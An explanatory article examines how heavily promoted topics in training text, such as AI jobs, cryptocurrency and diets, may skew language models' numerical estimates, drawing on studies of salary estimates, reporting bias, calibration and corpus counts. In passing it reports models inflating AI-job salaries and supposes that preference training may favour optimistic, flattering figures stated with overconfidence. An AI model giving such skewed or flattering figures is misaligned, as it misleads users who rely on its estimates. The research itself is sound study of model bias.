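# How heavily promoted topics in training data distort language models' numerical estimates

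## What a numerical belief is and what makes a topic overrepresented

A large language model is a computer program that produces text, and many people now use one to find or estimate quantities, such as what a job pays, how fast a market will grow, or how much weight people lose on a diet. The program learns from an enormous collection of human writing, which covers some subjects more than others. A promoted topic is a subject that has a great deal written about it online, mostly by people who want to recommend or sell it. Artificial intelligence, cryptocurrency and fad diets are examples. It is an open question whether this surplus of favourable text makes models' figures about promoted topics wrong, and if so, in which direction and by how much.

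Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 11 models to estimate a job's annual salary from its title, occupation, location, industry, fiscal year and number of positions. The models had no search tool or documents, and the researchers withheld the employer's name and the wage. The correct answers came from US Department of Labor records, which list a prevailing wage, or standard rate of pay, for each job. If the records give $120,000 for a machine learning engineer and a model answers $135,000, the answer is 12.5% too high. One such error means little, but errors start to matter if they are consistently in the same direction and are larger for jobs with AI in the title than for similar jobs without it, as they were in this experiment (about 11% too high against 3.5%).

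### From text to a number

The training corpus is the body of text from which a language model first learns to predict words. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). An algorithm then adjusts the model's internal settings to make the actual next token slightly more probable. After a vast number of these adjustments, a model given the words "the average salary of a machine learning engineer is" favours continuations like those in the corpus, but training never checks the figure against payroll data.

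Post-training is the later stage that uses examples, human preferences and rewards to turn the text predictor into an assistant. People supply this material too, which is why Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, think it likely that human biases enter models through training. If a finished assistant overestimates a salary, the error could therefore come from the corpus, post-training or both, and testing only the assistant cannot show which.

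A numerical belief is the figure, or spread of figures, that a model gives for a real quantity when it has no document to consult. "Belief" is shorthand here and doesn't imply conviction. Researchers can measure one in several ways. The simplest is to take a single answer, usually with the temperature (the model's randomness setting) at zero, as Trabelsi and colleagues did. Another is to raise the temperature, ask the same question fifty times, and look at the spread. A third is to ask for an interval, such as a range that should have a 90% chance of containing the true salary. Where the developer allows it, researchers can also inspect the token probabilities directly, but a number often spans several tokens, so a first token of "1" could begin either $15,000 or $150,000.

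These readings can disagree. A model might answer $135,000 fifty times out of fifty and still, when asked for a range, give $90,000 to $180,000. In *OpenEstimate*, Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025) asked models for a whole probability distribution, because a single figure shows how close a model came but not how uncertain it was. Each model had to choose a shape for the distribution, such as a bell curve for wages, and specify its centre and width. The 178 quantities came from job postings, company finance records and a US health survey. Most were narrowed by randomly chosen conditions, as in the mean weight of adults over 40 with diabetes and raised cholesterol who take medication for depression. Hardly anyone will have published that number, so a model has to estimate it rather than repeat it.

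### Three faults under one name

"Miscalibrated" is a common word for a model that gets numbers wrong, and it runs together an estimate that is off in one direction, an estimate that is merely noisy, and confidence that does not match accuracy. The signed error separates the first two. It is the estimate minus the true value, as a percentage of the true value, so that a positive result means too high:

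signed error (%) = 100 × (estimate − true value) ÷ true value

Suppose, with invented figures, that four jobs each pay $100,000.

- Off in one direction: the model answers $112,000, $109,000, $111,000 and $108,000.
 The signed errors are +12, +9, +11 and +8, and they average +10%.
- Merely noisy: the model answers $85,000, $118,000, $92,000 and $105,000.
 The signed errors are −15, +18, −8 and +5, and they average zero.
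- Confidence that does not match accuracy: for each of 100 jobs the model gives a range with 90% confidence.
 The true salary lies inside only 55 of the ranges.

Only the steady lean is a bias in the usual technical sense, which *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines as "systematic, reproducible deviations from correct answers". But the noisy model is no more useful for any single job, since its average error, ignoring sign, is 11.5%, against 10% for the model that leans. A score that ignores the sign of errors cannot show whether hype pushes estimates upwards. Mean absolute error, the main accuracy score in *OpenEstimate*, ignores the sign, so it gives little information about direction, though it may reflect general competence.

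Averaging percentage errors can also make large noise look like inflation, because an estimate of a salary can fall at most 100% short but can overshoot without limit. A model that doubles the true value half the time and halves it the other half has signed errors of +100% and −50%, which average +25%, although in terms of ratios it favours neither side. In a second experiment, on numbers of degrees awarded, Trabelsi and colleagues used the logarithm of the ratio between estimate and truth, on which doubling and halving cancel out.

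Calibration, in the strict sense, is agreement between stated confidence and how often the answers are right. For intervals, the natural measure is the hit rate, the share of a model's stated intervals that contain the true value. In the example, the hit rate was 55% when it should have been 90%. A low hit rate can mean that the ranges are too narrow, or that they are reasonably wide but centred on the wrong value. A high hit rate doesn't require much knowledge, since a range from $20,000 to $500,000 will contain nearly every salary. People also have low hit rates. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes experiments in which people set bounds that should have held the true value 98% of the time, but 20 to 50% of the true values fell outside.

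The faults also need different treatment. A post-hoc correction, an adjustment made after training to the prompt, the model's internal state or its output, could in principle lower every salary estimate by 10%. The same correction would leave the noisy model's scatter almost unchanged and add a downward bias.

### Overrepresented relative to what?

Whether a topic is overrepresented depends on the baseline. Artificial intelligence might be heavily overrepresented relative to its share of the workforce, but less so relative to the share of people who use it. For a diet, the sensible baseline is the number of trials and what they found. For causes of death, it can be the number of deaths, and by that measure American news coverage is badly out of proportion. Chronic diseases account for 70% of US deaths, yet homicide and terrorism receive more coverage, according to Annenberg School for Communication's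 *How News Coverage Distorts America's Leading Causes of Death*. Media Bias Detector's *Death in the News* compares monthly death counts for fourteen risks with articles from several major US publishers between 1999 and 2020, and finds a similar result.

Even counting deaths by cause involves choices. Our World in Data added terrorism to its comparison for 2023 because the media often cover it, and had to take the number of deaths from a separate index because the US health statistics have no such category. A list of causes chosen with the news in mind is more likely to include over-covered ones.

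For numerical beliefs, the standard for calling a topic overrepresented matters mainly in choosing which topics to test, since the test itself compares a model's figure with the recorded one. A topic can fill a huge part of the training corpus and still have correct figures, so it helps to separate volume from slant. Volume is how much text the corpus has on a topic, and slant is how far the figures in that text lean one way from the true value. Football results have great volume but very little slant, because newspapers print the actual scores. An obscure food supplement that a dozen sellers describe may be heavily slanted despite having almost no volume.

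Selective reporting can create slant without anyone lying. People don't report some outcomes, often failures, so true statements together give a false picture. Suppose ten people buy a new digital coin. Two double their money and write about it, while eight lose half and write nothing. The posts show an average gain of 100%, but the ten buyers lost 20% on average. Fact-checking each post would not reveal the problem, because every post is accurate. Reweighting means changing how often kinds of text are used in training without changing the text. It could make the two posts count for less, but it could not supply the eight missing accounts.

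Missing text is hard to measure because it leaves nothing to count. Casolino (2020), in *Large scale analysis of violent death count in daily newspapers*, worked around this using about 42 million records from the archives of *The New York Times* and three Italian papers. Casolino estimates from breaks in the historical trend that about 75% of domestic deaths and suicides went unreported in the Italian press under censorship, during the First World War and the Fascist period. The papers were also selective without censorship, though less so. They ran fewer stories about foreign incidents with few dead than the overall pattern predicts, and the shortfall grew with distance.

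### The human precedent: newspapers and causes of death

In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, the psychologists Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) asked people a closely related question. They chose 41 causes of death, from botulism to heart disease, for which the United States had yearly statistics. In one experiment, 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters saw 106 pairs of causes and judged which cause in each pair was more likely to kill a randomly chosen American, and how many times more likely. In another, 74 people estimated yearly deaths directly. As a starting point, the researchers told some of them that motor vehicle accidents killed 50,000 people a year, and the others that electrocution killed 1,000.

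People knew roughly which causes of death were common and which were rare, but their errors were large. Their direct estimates put deaths from accidents about level with deaths from disease, although disease killed about 15 times as many people. Those who had heard the larger starting figure gave higher estimates for 34 of the 41 causes. Overall, people overestimated rare causes and underestimated common ones. Lichtenstein and colleagues fitted a curve to this pattern for each group. Estimates for tornadoes, floods and homicide were above the curve, while those for diabetes, stroke and asthma were below it. The two groups, which had heard different starting figures, deviated from their curves in nearly the same way, with a correlation of .91.

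A cause of death counts as "overestimated" here if the typical answer is higher than the curve predicts for a cause that common, even if it is below the true figure. Homicide killed about 18,860 people a year, and the typical answer from the group given the motor vehicle figure was 8,441, about 55% too low. Homicide still ranks among the overestimated causes because that answer was 2.1 times what the curve predicts. Models' figures for a promoted topic may likewise be high only in comparison with their figures for neighbouring topics.

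To see where the pattern came from, the researchers counted the deaths reported in the daily newspaper of Eugene, Oregon, over 184 days in 1975 and measured the column space they received. The newspaper reported no deaths from 19 of the 41 causes, including diabetes and breast cancer. Homicide killed 23% fewer people than suicide, yet the newspaper reported 9.6 times as many homicide deaths and gave them 15 times the space. The number of reported deaths predicted the deviations from the curve better than any other single measure, with correlations of .59 and .56 in the two groups. Combs and Slovic (1979) compared newspapers on opposite coasts and found much the same distortion in both. Slovic and colleagues report that judged frequency correlated at about .70 with the number of deaths in the newspapers, and at .89 and .85 when true frequency was held constant. They add that readers' opinions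 may also influence coverage, since editors print what readers already think is important.

Lichtenstein and colleagues explained the effect of publicity and memorable events to a new group and asked them to allow for it, but the group's answers were no better than those of people who had received no explanation.

The evidence for the best-known part of this result has since weakened. *The perception of dramatic risks* (Pachur, 2024) reanalysed the 1978 data with two later datasets, one German and one Swiss, both of which Pachur had helped to collect. The media overrepresented dramatic causes of death in all three datasets, but people's estimates showed the same bias only in the original. The pooled data gave moderate evidence that the estimates have no such bias. In every dataset, the number of cases people could recall among their family, friends and acquaintances predicted their estimates.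 The comparison used rank order, which can miss finer distortions, but it leaves the textbook claim that news coverage distorts frequency judgments with narrow support.

This precedent is only suggestive for language models. Nobody was promoting homicide, so the studies are evidence about volume and selective reporting and hardly at all about promotion. Each news story about a murder is also one more instance of the thing to be counted, so extra stories could plausibly raise the estimate, whereas extra articles about AI jobs do not raise the apparent salary unless their figures run high or their favourable tone carries over into the number. The order of cause and effect is clearer with models, because the corpus exists before the model and the model's answers cannot have shaped it, except where earlier models wrote some of the text. But Pachur's explanation for people's relative immunity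 is that they set media reports aside and rely on cases they know personally. A model that answers without search has no such cases, so any protection must come from better figures elsewhere in its training data, such as official wage tables, and from how much weight those figures carry against the rest.

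## How skewed text becomes a skewed number

The corpus shapes a model's figures through the training loss, a penalty that the training algorithm makes as small as it can. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give the standard loss, known as cross-entropy, which in plain notation is:

loss = average of −log p̂(x), over texts x drawn from p

Here p is the distribution of text that the corpus is sampled from, and p̂(x) is the probability that the model gives to the text x. The lower the probability the model gave the actual text, the larger the penalty. The formula does not include the true value of the quantity. The average penalty is smallest when p̂ equals p, which means the model gives each possible continuation a probability equal to its share of the text.

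Suppose, with invented figures, that 80% of the documents about an asset claim a yearly return of 30%, 20% report an audited return of 5%, and the audited figure is correct. When predicting the return, a model that gives the 30% figure a probability of 0.8 and the 5% figure a probability of 0.2 has an average loss of 0.50. A model that splits the probability evenly has a loss of 0.69, and one that is 99% sure of the correct figure has a loss of 3.69. Training would therefore push the last model away from the truth until it reached the 80/20 split.

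The answer a user sees then depends on how the program picks from these probabilities. At temperature zero it gives 30% every time, a signed error of +500%. If a researcher samples fifty answers, about forty will be 30% and ten will be 5%. Their average will be about 25%, which appears in none of the documents.

Training could still favour the truth if true statements fit together better than false ones. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) found that small models trained on contradictory maths solutions had only a modest preference for the correct ones when the errors were scattered. The models almost never filtered out a consistent false rule. When 80% of the solutions followed that rule, they preferred the false solution in 90% of pairs.

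A model might even give the minority figure less probability than its share of the training text. In *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022) trained models on an artificial language whose sentence probabilities they could compute exactly. The models underestimated the probability of the language's sentences, especially rare ones, and more training data reduced this error but didn't eliminate it. However, the lost probability went to garbled sentences rather than common ones, so this is weak evidence that a majority figure gains probability at a minority figure's expense.

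### What volume adds

A simple averaging learner shows how the amount of text comes in. Before reading about the asset, it expects a return of 7%, which it has picked up from text about other investments, and it holds that estimate with the weight of 50 documents. The documents it then reads average 25% (80% of them at 30% and 20% at 5%). After n documents its estimate is:

estimate = (50 × 7% + n × 25%) ÷ (50 + n)

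The last column of the table gives the same learner documents that all report the correct 5%.

| Documents read | Estimate from slanted text (average 25%) | Estimate from accurate text (average 5%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.0% | 7.0% |
| 10 | 10.0% | 6.7% |
| 100 | 19.0% | 5.7% |
| 1,000 | 24.1% | 5.1% |

More text about a topic biases an estimate only if the text is slanted. Additional accurate documents bring the estimate closer to the truth, but additional slanted ones outweigh the model's sober starting point until the estimate is almost as wrong as the documents. A thousand slanted sellers' pages about a famous asset therefore distort the estimate nearly as much as any number of such pages could, while ten equally slanted pages about an obscure asset have a limited effect.

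This is a simplification, because a language model does not count documents or keep a running average, and nobody knows what weight its starting point would have. Copies complicate it further, because a careful reader treats a hundred reprints of one press release as a single piece of evidence, while every copy that the developer fails to remove contributes to the training loss.

A language model differs from the simple learner mainly in that it predicts each word from the words before it. If the phrase "the audited accounts show" comes before 5% in nearly every document that contains it, a model that predicts 5% after that phrase has a lower loss than one that gives the 80/20 split everywhere. Training therefore rewards the model for distinguishing the two kinds of document. The same model could answer 30% to a plain question about the return and 5% to a question about the audited return.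 In that case the skew is in the default answer, and users will get the sellers' figure unless they know to ask for the audited one.

### True documents and missing failures

Selective reporting can skew a corpus even when every document in it is true, whereas the worked example requires somebody to publish a wrong figure. *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (Gordon and Van Durme, 2013) calls any mismatch between how common something is and how often people write about it "reporting bias". Its phrase counts come from about a trillion words of web text collected around 2006. "Won the race" appeared 66,011 times and "lost the race" 10,430 times, although most races have at least as many losers as winners. "Murdered" appeared more than four times as often as "hugged". Plane crashes were mentioned over twice as often as motorcycle crashes, although in one year of that period the United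 States had 83 plane crashes and 101,474 motorcycle crashes.

Gordon and Van Durme attribute this skew to ordinary norms of communication. People leave out what they expect readers to know already and write about what they think will matter or interest. With promoted topics, sellers also have a commercial motive to keep quiet about failures, and disappointed buyers may not want to publicize their losses.

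Leaving out failed coins can greatly inflate estimates of cryptocurrency returns. In September 2025, the database behind *Cryptocurrency as an Investable Asset Class* (2025) held 18,622 listed coins and 29,230 delisted ones, so about 61% of the total had been delisted. *Survivorship and Delisting Bias in Cryptocurrency Markets* (2022) uses 3,904 coins from 2014 to 2021 to estimate that leaving out dead coins raises the average yearly return by 0.93 percentage points when coins are weighted by market value, and by 62.19 points when they are weighted equally. The difference suggests that most of the dead coins were small. A language model with the same gaps in its training data might be nearly right about the return on the whole market and badly wrong about the return on an average coin. This is an inference, because neither work tested a language model.

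Companies that want a drug approved in the United States must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the results of all their later-stage trials, so researchers can check the published record against a complete list. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) compared the FDA's files with journal articles for 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. All 15 trials that the FDA judged positive appeared in journals with the same conclusion, but only 7 of the other 15 did. For vilazodone, the companies published the two positive trials and none of the five negative ones.

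On a standardised scale, the drugs' average advantage over placebo was 0.29 in the journals and 0.24 in the FDA files, so the journal figure was about 21% too high. For older antidepressants the gap was twice as wide, at 0.10. Missing trials explain only part of the difference, because the journals also published some negative trials in articles that presented them as successes. Slant and missing information can occur together, and someone who read only the journals could not separate them. But the FDA's reviews are public, so a corpus that includes them contains the correction.

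Researchers have traced reporting bias from text into models mainly by studying a very simple quantity, the typical colour of objects. People seldom bother to write that a banana is yellow. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) found that models' errors about an object's colour correlated with the reporting bias for that object. *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (2022), by Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, tested much larger models and concluded that they overcame some kinds of reporting bias that smaller ones had amplified. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026), however, found that for models that learn from captioned images, greater size and more data did not improve the basic kinds of reasoning that people leave out of captions. Asking caption writers to include them showed promise.

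These results are compatible if a large model can recover facts that a few people have written down but not facts that almost nobody has. Failed coins probably fall between these two cases, because their former owners write little about them, but exchanges publish delisting notices and databases keep the old prices.

### Why more text can also improve a number

A famous asset also attracts auditors, regulators, journalists and sceptics, so the text about it includes court records, company filings and hostile newspaper columns as well as sales material. An obscure asset may have only ten documents, all written by sellers. If the share of sober text grows with the total amount of text, more text can make a model's estimates more accurate.

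There is a mathematical reason to expect this for individual facts. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved that a calibrated model invents false statements about arbitrary facts, which no rule can predict (such as what a particular person had for lunch), at a rate at least close to the share of such facts that appear exactly once in the training data. In an example from Kalai and colleagues, if 20% of the birthdays in a corpus appear once, a model newly pretrained on it should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. This statistical pressure doesn't apply to facts that appear many times, like Einstein's birthday, so a model should rarely have to invent Bitcoin's price on a famous day.

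An average return or a typical salary is different, because the corpus contains many conflicting figures for it. In the worked example, the estimate for the asset with ten documents was 10.0%. The estimate for an asset with 1,000 documents would be as accurate only if audited reports made up about 79% of the text, rather than 20%. A language model could reach that accuracy with a smaller share if it learned to give more weight to reliable sources, but the training loss rewards that only where it helps to predict the next word.

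Corrections also differ in how well they work. In *Negation Neglect*, Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) invented claims, such as the singer Ed Sheeran winning Olympic gold in the 100 metres, and trained a large finished model further on documents about them. The model's answers endorsed the claims 2.5% of the time before this training, and 88.6% of the time after training on documents with long warnings that the story was false. When the documents also gave the true version of events, the rate was 39.9%. When the denial was part of the sentence itself, as in "Ed Sheeran did not win", the rates for the two claims tested were 0% and 7%. *Believe It or Not* (2025) found that disclaimers weakened a model's acceptance of outrageous claims but had little or no effect on plausible ones.

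An inflated return is usually a plausible claim. A sceptical article that quotes the 30% figure and rebuts it two paragraphs later could therefore do less to correct a model's estimate than a plain sentence stating that the audited return was 5%. It is uncertain how far this applies to the original training, because both experiments gave a model a concentrated set of documents about one claim, whereas the training corpus mixes such documents with text on many other subjects.

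### What calibration theory covers

Kalai and Vempala assume that the training text contains no errors, as do Kalai and colleagues in their main theorems. The theorems explain why a model would make mistakes even after learning from perfect text. Kalai and colleagues discuss errors in the text in one informal paragraph on "garbage in, garbage out". They write that large corpora contain many errors, which models may copy, and they expect higher error rates with realistic text than with perfect text. The theory does not give the size or direction of the error for a promoted topic.

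A model could be both wrong and well calibrated. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, consider a model that is right only 60% of the time when it is 70% confident. Lowering its confidence in such cases would reduce the loss, so training should already have made that easy improvement. But during training, "right" means in agreement with the text. In the worked example, a model that gives the 30% return a probability of 0.8 is perfectly calibrated against the corpus, but its most confident answer is wrong every time when checked against the audited accounts.

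Nakkiran and colleagues tested their argument in more than 650 experiments with models of many sizes. Before post-training, models were nearly always well calibrated when they answered trivia and maths questions without reasoning first. The researchers scored the models against the correct answers, which on trivia mostly agree with what people write. On promoted topics, what people write may differ from the correct answers, and the experiments did not include such topics.

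*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tested models on 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly because of a popular misconception. The best model at the time answered 58% truthfully, compared with 94% for people, and the largest models were generally the least truthful. Lin and colleagues had expected this pattern if models learn false answers from their training text, because larger models fit that text more closely. The models are now very old, and the questions were chosen to make them give wrong answers, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems. The results do show that fitting the training text more closely can make answers less truthful.

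### What post-training can add

Kalai and colleagues report that post-training has since reduced errors of this sort, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. A salary estimate that is 12% too high is harder to correct this way, because it looks plausible and the person rating it will seldom know the right figure.

Post-training can also make a skewed figure sound more certain. Most tests developers use give a point for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a model scores best by always guessing. A model with an 80/20 split would then learn to state 30% without hedging. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of one model, Mistral-7B. The original and a version trained on examples of good answers were fairly well calibrated. A version also trained on preferences between answers was much worse calibrated. Across their experiments, post-trained models were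 typically overconfident. These results don't show whether post-training moves the figures up or down.

Preference training could skew a model's estimates if raters like encouraging answers. In a common form of this training, the ideal result multiplies the odds between two answers by a factor that depends on how much better the preferred one scores. Suppose a model gives a sober estimate of 5% a probability of 0.6 and an optimistic estimate of 30% a probability of 0.4, and the preference for good news triples the odds of the optimistic one. Its probability rises to 0.67, and the answer at temperature zero jumps from 5% to 30%, although most of the corpus was sober. A developer's own example answers could have a similar effect if they are enthusiastic about technology. Developers also have reasons to make their assistants cautious about money and health, which might lower figures for cryptocurrency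 and diets but not for AI jobs.

### Four accounts and their predictions

Four things could therefore inflate a model's figure: the amount of text on a topic, the slant of the figures in that text, the absence of failures from it, and post-training. Each would cause errors in different places and need a different remedy.

| Account | Where the error should appear | What should reduce it |
|---|---|---|
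| Volume | On heavily covered topics, even those with accurate published figures | Less text on the topic, whatever its figures |
| Slant | On topics whose published figures lean, and in the same direction | Reweighting towards sober sources, or a question that names one |
| Missing information | In averages that should include failures, more than in figures for well-documented cases | Adding records of the failures |
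| Post-training | In the finished assistant but not in the model it was made from | Changing the examples, preferences or rewards |

The volume account is more plausible for counts, such as the number of companies that use AI, than for prices and salaries, because each mention could be mistaken for another case, as with newspaper reports of murders. To separate volume from slant, researchers need topics with plentiful text that understates the figure in question. For example, if most writing about an industry comes from critics who understate its profits, the slant account predicts estimates that are too low, while the volume account predicts estimates that are too high.

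To test for missing information, researchers can compare a model's estimate for one well-documented case with its estimate for the group that case belongs to. If a model is accurate about Bitcoin's past return but much too high about the average coin's, it probably lacks information about coins that failed. Forecasts of company results offer a related test, since models' forecasts rise when negative news is missing. To test the effect of post-training, researchers can put the same questions to a model before and after it, but only if the developer has released both versions.

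Three of the accounts fit the inflated AI salary estimates in the experiment by Trabelsi and colleagues, and all three can be true at once. Articles may quote unusually high offers, people on ordinary pay may not write about it, or post-training may have made the assistants favourable to AI. If volume matters only because more text moves a model's estimate away from a cautious starting point and toward the published figures, errors should grow with volume on slanted topics and shrink with it on topics whose published figures are accurate. Experiments can test this by varying how often a claim is repeated in training. An audit that pooled both kinds of topic might find no relation between volume and error, even though volume affected the estimates on every topic.

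## Evidence from counting words in training data

Some developers publish the corpus their model learned from, so researchers can measure how much text it contains about a subject. They count the documents or short passages that contain a term, such as "diabetes", or both terms of a pair, such as "Dante" and "Florence". Then they question a model trained on that corpus and compare its answers with the counts and, where good records exist, with the correct answers. The counts measure only the volume of text, so researchers also have to check the content of the documents to measure slant.

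Researchers do much of this counting with two search tools. What's In My Big Data? (WIMBD) counts the documents that contain given terms and retrieves them. Infini-gram counts exact phrases. It keeps a list of every position in the corpus, sorted by the text that follows, so all copies of a phrase sit next to each other. According to *Infini-gram* (2024), the tool can count a phrase in RedPajama, an open corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, in less than 20 milliseconds on average. It also covers the open corpora Dolma, the Pile and C4.

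These tools match text regardless of meaning, so a count for "CA" can include both cancer and California, and a count for "white" may include descriptions of blood cells. Capitalization can change infini-gram's counts, and the tool can search for two terms together only within 1,000 tokens, as *Counting Clues* (2025) notes. To correct the counts for ambiguous medical abbreviations, Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025), in *Diagnosing our datasets*, had GPT-4o read up to 500 matching documents for each abbreviation and estimate how many used the medical meaning. The corrected counts correlated with models' accuracy on the abbreviations at 0.56 to 0.72, compared with 0.44 to 0.66 for the raw counts.

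The method works best when the corpus is public, but the leading companies keep theirs secret. Most of the models researchers have studied this way are therefore small or old.

Nobody appears to have published a count of the text about AI jobs, cryptocurrency or fad diets in an open corpus alongside a model's numerical estimates for those topics. WebOrganizer, which sorts web pages by topic, gives shares for subjects such as finance and health, which are too broad for this purpose. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) write in *Alignment Pretraining* that training corpora contain extensive discussion of AI systems, but they study how those systems behave, not what AI jobs pay. The closest available diet count is for Gerson therapy, a strict plant-based diet that its promoters present as a cancer treatment. Jia and colleagues estimate that about 7,200 documents in Dolma support using it to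 treat cancer, and that these make up 52% of the documents that take a side.

Volume would also be easy to count for the other topics, since a search takes little time. Slant would take more work to measure, because someone would have to extract the salaries or returns quoted in the documents and compare them with official records.

### Frequent numbers and rare facts

Early studies tested whether models do better on material that appears more often in their training data. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, counted how often each whole number of up to six digits appears in the Pile, then tested three models trained on that dataset with problems such as 23 × 18. The accuracy of the largest model, GPT-J, differed by more than 20 percentage points between problems with 23 and problems with 24, although a model that has learned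 to multiply should do equally well on both.

Razeghi and colleagues compared a model's accuracy on the tenth of numbers that appeared most often in its training data with its accuracy on the tenth that appeared least often. With two worked examples in the prompt, GPT-J got 36% of multiplication problems right, and the gap between the two groups was 78 percentage points. On addition problems, it got 88% right and the gap was 17 points. With eight examples, the gap disappeared when the model converted decades to years, which only requires adding a zero. Even the least frequent numbers appeared millions of times in the training data. The researchers do not claim that frequency causes the gap, and current models rarely fail at such problems.

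For facts, there is better evidence that the training text itself affects accuracy. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) took trivia questions such as "In what city was the poet Dante born?" and counted the documents that mention both the subject and the answer. The accuracy of BLOOM, a large open model of the time, rose from 25% on questions with about 10 such documents to over 55% on questions with about 10,000. The counts were rough, since in a hand check of 300 documents, a third contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant.

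The researchers then removed the documents relevant to a sample of questions, about 30% of C4, and trained a new model on the rest. Its accuracy fell most on questions that had originally had many relevant documents. They also checked whether questions about rare facts are inherently harder. People who could see the source text did best on those questions, while the models did worst on them.

Counting only the documents that mention the subject was less informative. When the subject and answer appeared together fewer than five times, the subject's count no longer correlated with accuracy. If the same holds for salaries, a million pages about AI will do little to teach a model what a machine learning engineer earns unless some of them state the salary.

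Kandpal and colleagues also ranked the questions by number of relevant documents in each of five corpora, and the rankings correlated at 0.87 to 0.97. Counts from an open corpus may therefore be a fair guide to which facts a secret corpus covers well, at least for trivia.

### Frequency and the model's internal state

*On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) connects these counts to what happens inside a model. A model represents each word as a long list of numbers. For some kinds of fact, such as which city is a country's capital, one simple mathematical rule (a linear transformation) converts the list for any subject into the list for its answer. The researchers tested such rules for about two dozen kinds of fact by using each rule to edit the model's internal state, for example so that it would say Miles Davis played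 the guitar instead of the trumpet, and recording how often the edit succeeded.

The success rate correlated at 0.82 with how often subjects and answers had appeared together in training. The correlation was weaker for counts of subjects alone (0.66) and answers alone (0.59). In OLMo-7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters, the rule worked almost perfectly once the pairs for a kind of fact had appeared together about 1,000 times on average, whether that happened early or late in training, while a smaller version needed about 4,000 times.

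A model can still know a fact without such a simple rule. OLMo-7B named the right constellation for a star 84% of the time, even though stars and their constellations appeared together only about 21 times on average and only 44% of the edits worked.

Merullo and colleagues also used a model's internal state to estimate how often a term appeared in its corpus. For the answers to factual questions, the estimate was within a factor of ten about 70% of the time. When they fitted the method on OLMo and applied it to GPT-J, which has a different corpus, the figure was 65%. The method could therefore show roughly how often a particular coin or diet appears in a model's training data when the model's weights are public but its corpus is secret. However, individual estimates can be very inaccurate. Starting from Prince Harry, the method estimated that Princess Diana appeared 131 times in the Pile,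 where the actual count was 27,094.

Each of these questions has one correct answer, which most documents presumably give, so more text helps. One would expect the opposite if volume alone made figures wrong. The finding may not apply to typical salaries, because published figures for them conflict.

### Text, model and reality side by side

*Cross-Care* (Chen, Gallifant and colleagues, 2024) compared what the corpus contains, what the model's output favours and what is true. It counted how often each of 89 diseases is mentioned near each of six racial or ethnic groups and three gender groups in the Pile. Only 15 of the diseases had suitable official US figures for how common they are in each group.

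The researchers measured the probability each model assigned to certain sentences, rather than asking the models for rates. They wrote ten sentence patterns, such as "[Disease] patients are usually [group] in America", and filled in each disease and group. For each disease, they averaged the results over the ten patterns to rank the groups. They compared rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, −1 when one reverses the other, and around 0 when they are unrelated.

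The three rankings can differ widely, as they do for diabetes. The model in the table, Llama 3 70B, was trained on a different corpus.

| Group | Mentions near diabetes in the Pile | People with diabetes per 10,000 | Rank in the Pile | Rank in Llama 3 | Rank in reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 129,358 | 860 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Black | 73,293 | 1,310 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Asian | 28,723 | 1,140 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
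| Hispanic | 24,370 | 1,320 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Indigenous | 13,062 | 2,350 | 5 | 4 | 1 |

For models trained only on the Pile, the rankings had near-zero agreement with reality at every model size. They were usually closer to the text than to reality, especially for gender, but they did not match the text closely either. The models almost always ranked Hispanic people second from last, whereas Indigenous people hold that place in the text for 86 of the 89 diseases. Larger models matched the text's gender pattern less closely than smaller ones, and the models did not match the text better for diseases that appear in it often. Among the other models, which included versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen, the best agreement with reality was 0.32 and the median was −0.07.

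Post-training did not fix this. Two versions of Llama 2 70B, one trained further on example answers and the other also on preferences, ranked racial groups in nearly the same order as the original. The official chat version changed the order more. In English, agreement with reality on race fell from −0.11 in the original to −0.21 in the chat version. On gender it rose from −0.47 to −0.07, which is still no sign of knowledge. In Chinese, the original ranked men first for 88 of the 89 diseases, while the chat version ranked non-binary people first for 88.

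Some of the models' rankings cast doubt on whether the sentence patterns measure their estimates of disease rates. Llama 3 ranked Asian people first and Hispanic people last for all 15 diseases with official figures, from deafness to COVID-19. The original Llama 2 ranked White people first for every disease in Chinese and Black people first for every disease in Spanish. A model with a stable estimate of who gets a disease would give the same ranking in both languages. The method may mostly detect which group's name sounds natural in such a sentence, and the same model might do better if asked for the rate directly.

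The comparison between text and reality is also flawed because it sets total mentions against rates. White people are a much larger group, so even a corpus that mentioned every patient once would mention White patients most. *Seeds of Stereotypes* (Hansen, Andersen and colleagues, 2024) puts White people at 57.84% of the US population and Native Americans at 0.68%. Combined with the rates in the table, these shares imply roughly 31 White people with diabetes for every Indigenous person with it. In the Pile, the ratio of mentions is about 10 to one. The Pile therefore mentions Indigenous people more often per patient than White people, although the rankings suggest the reverse.

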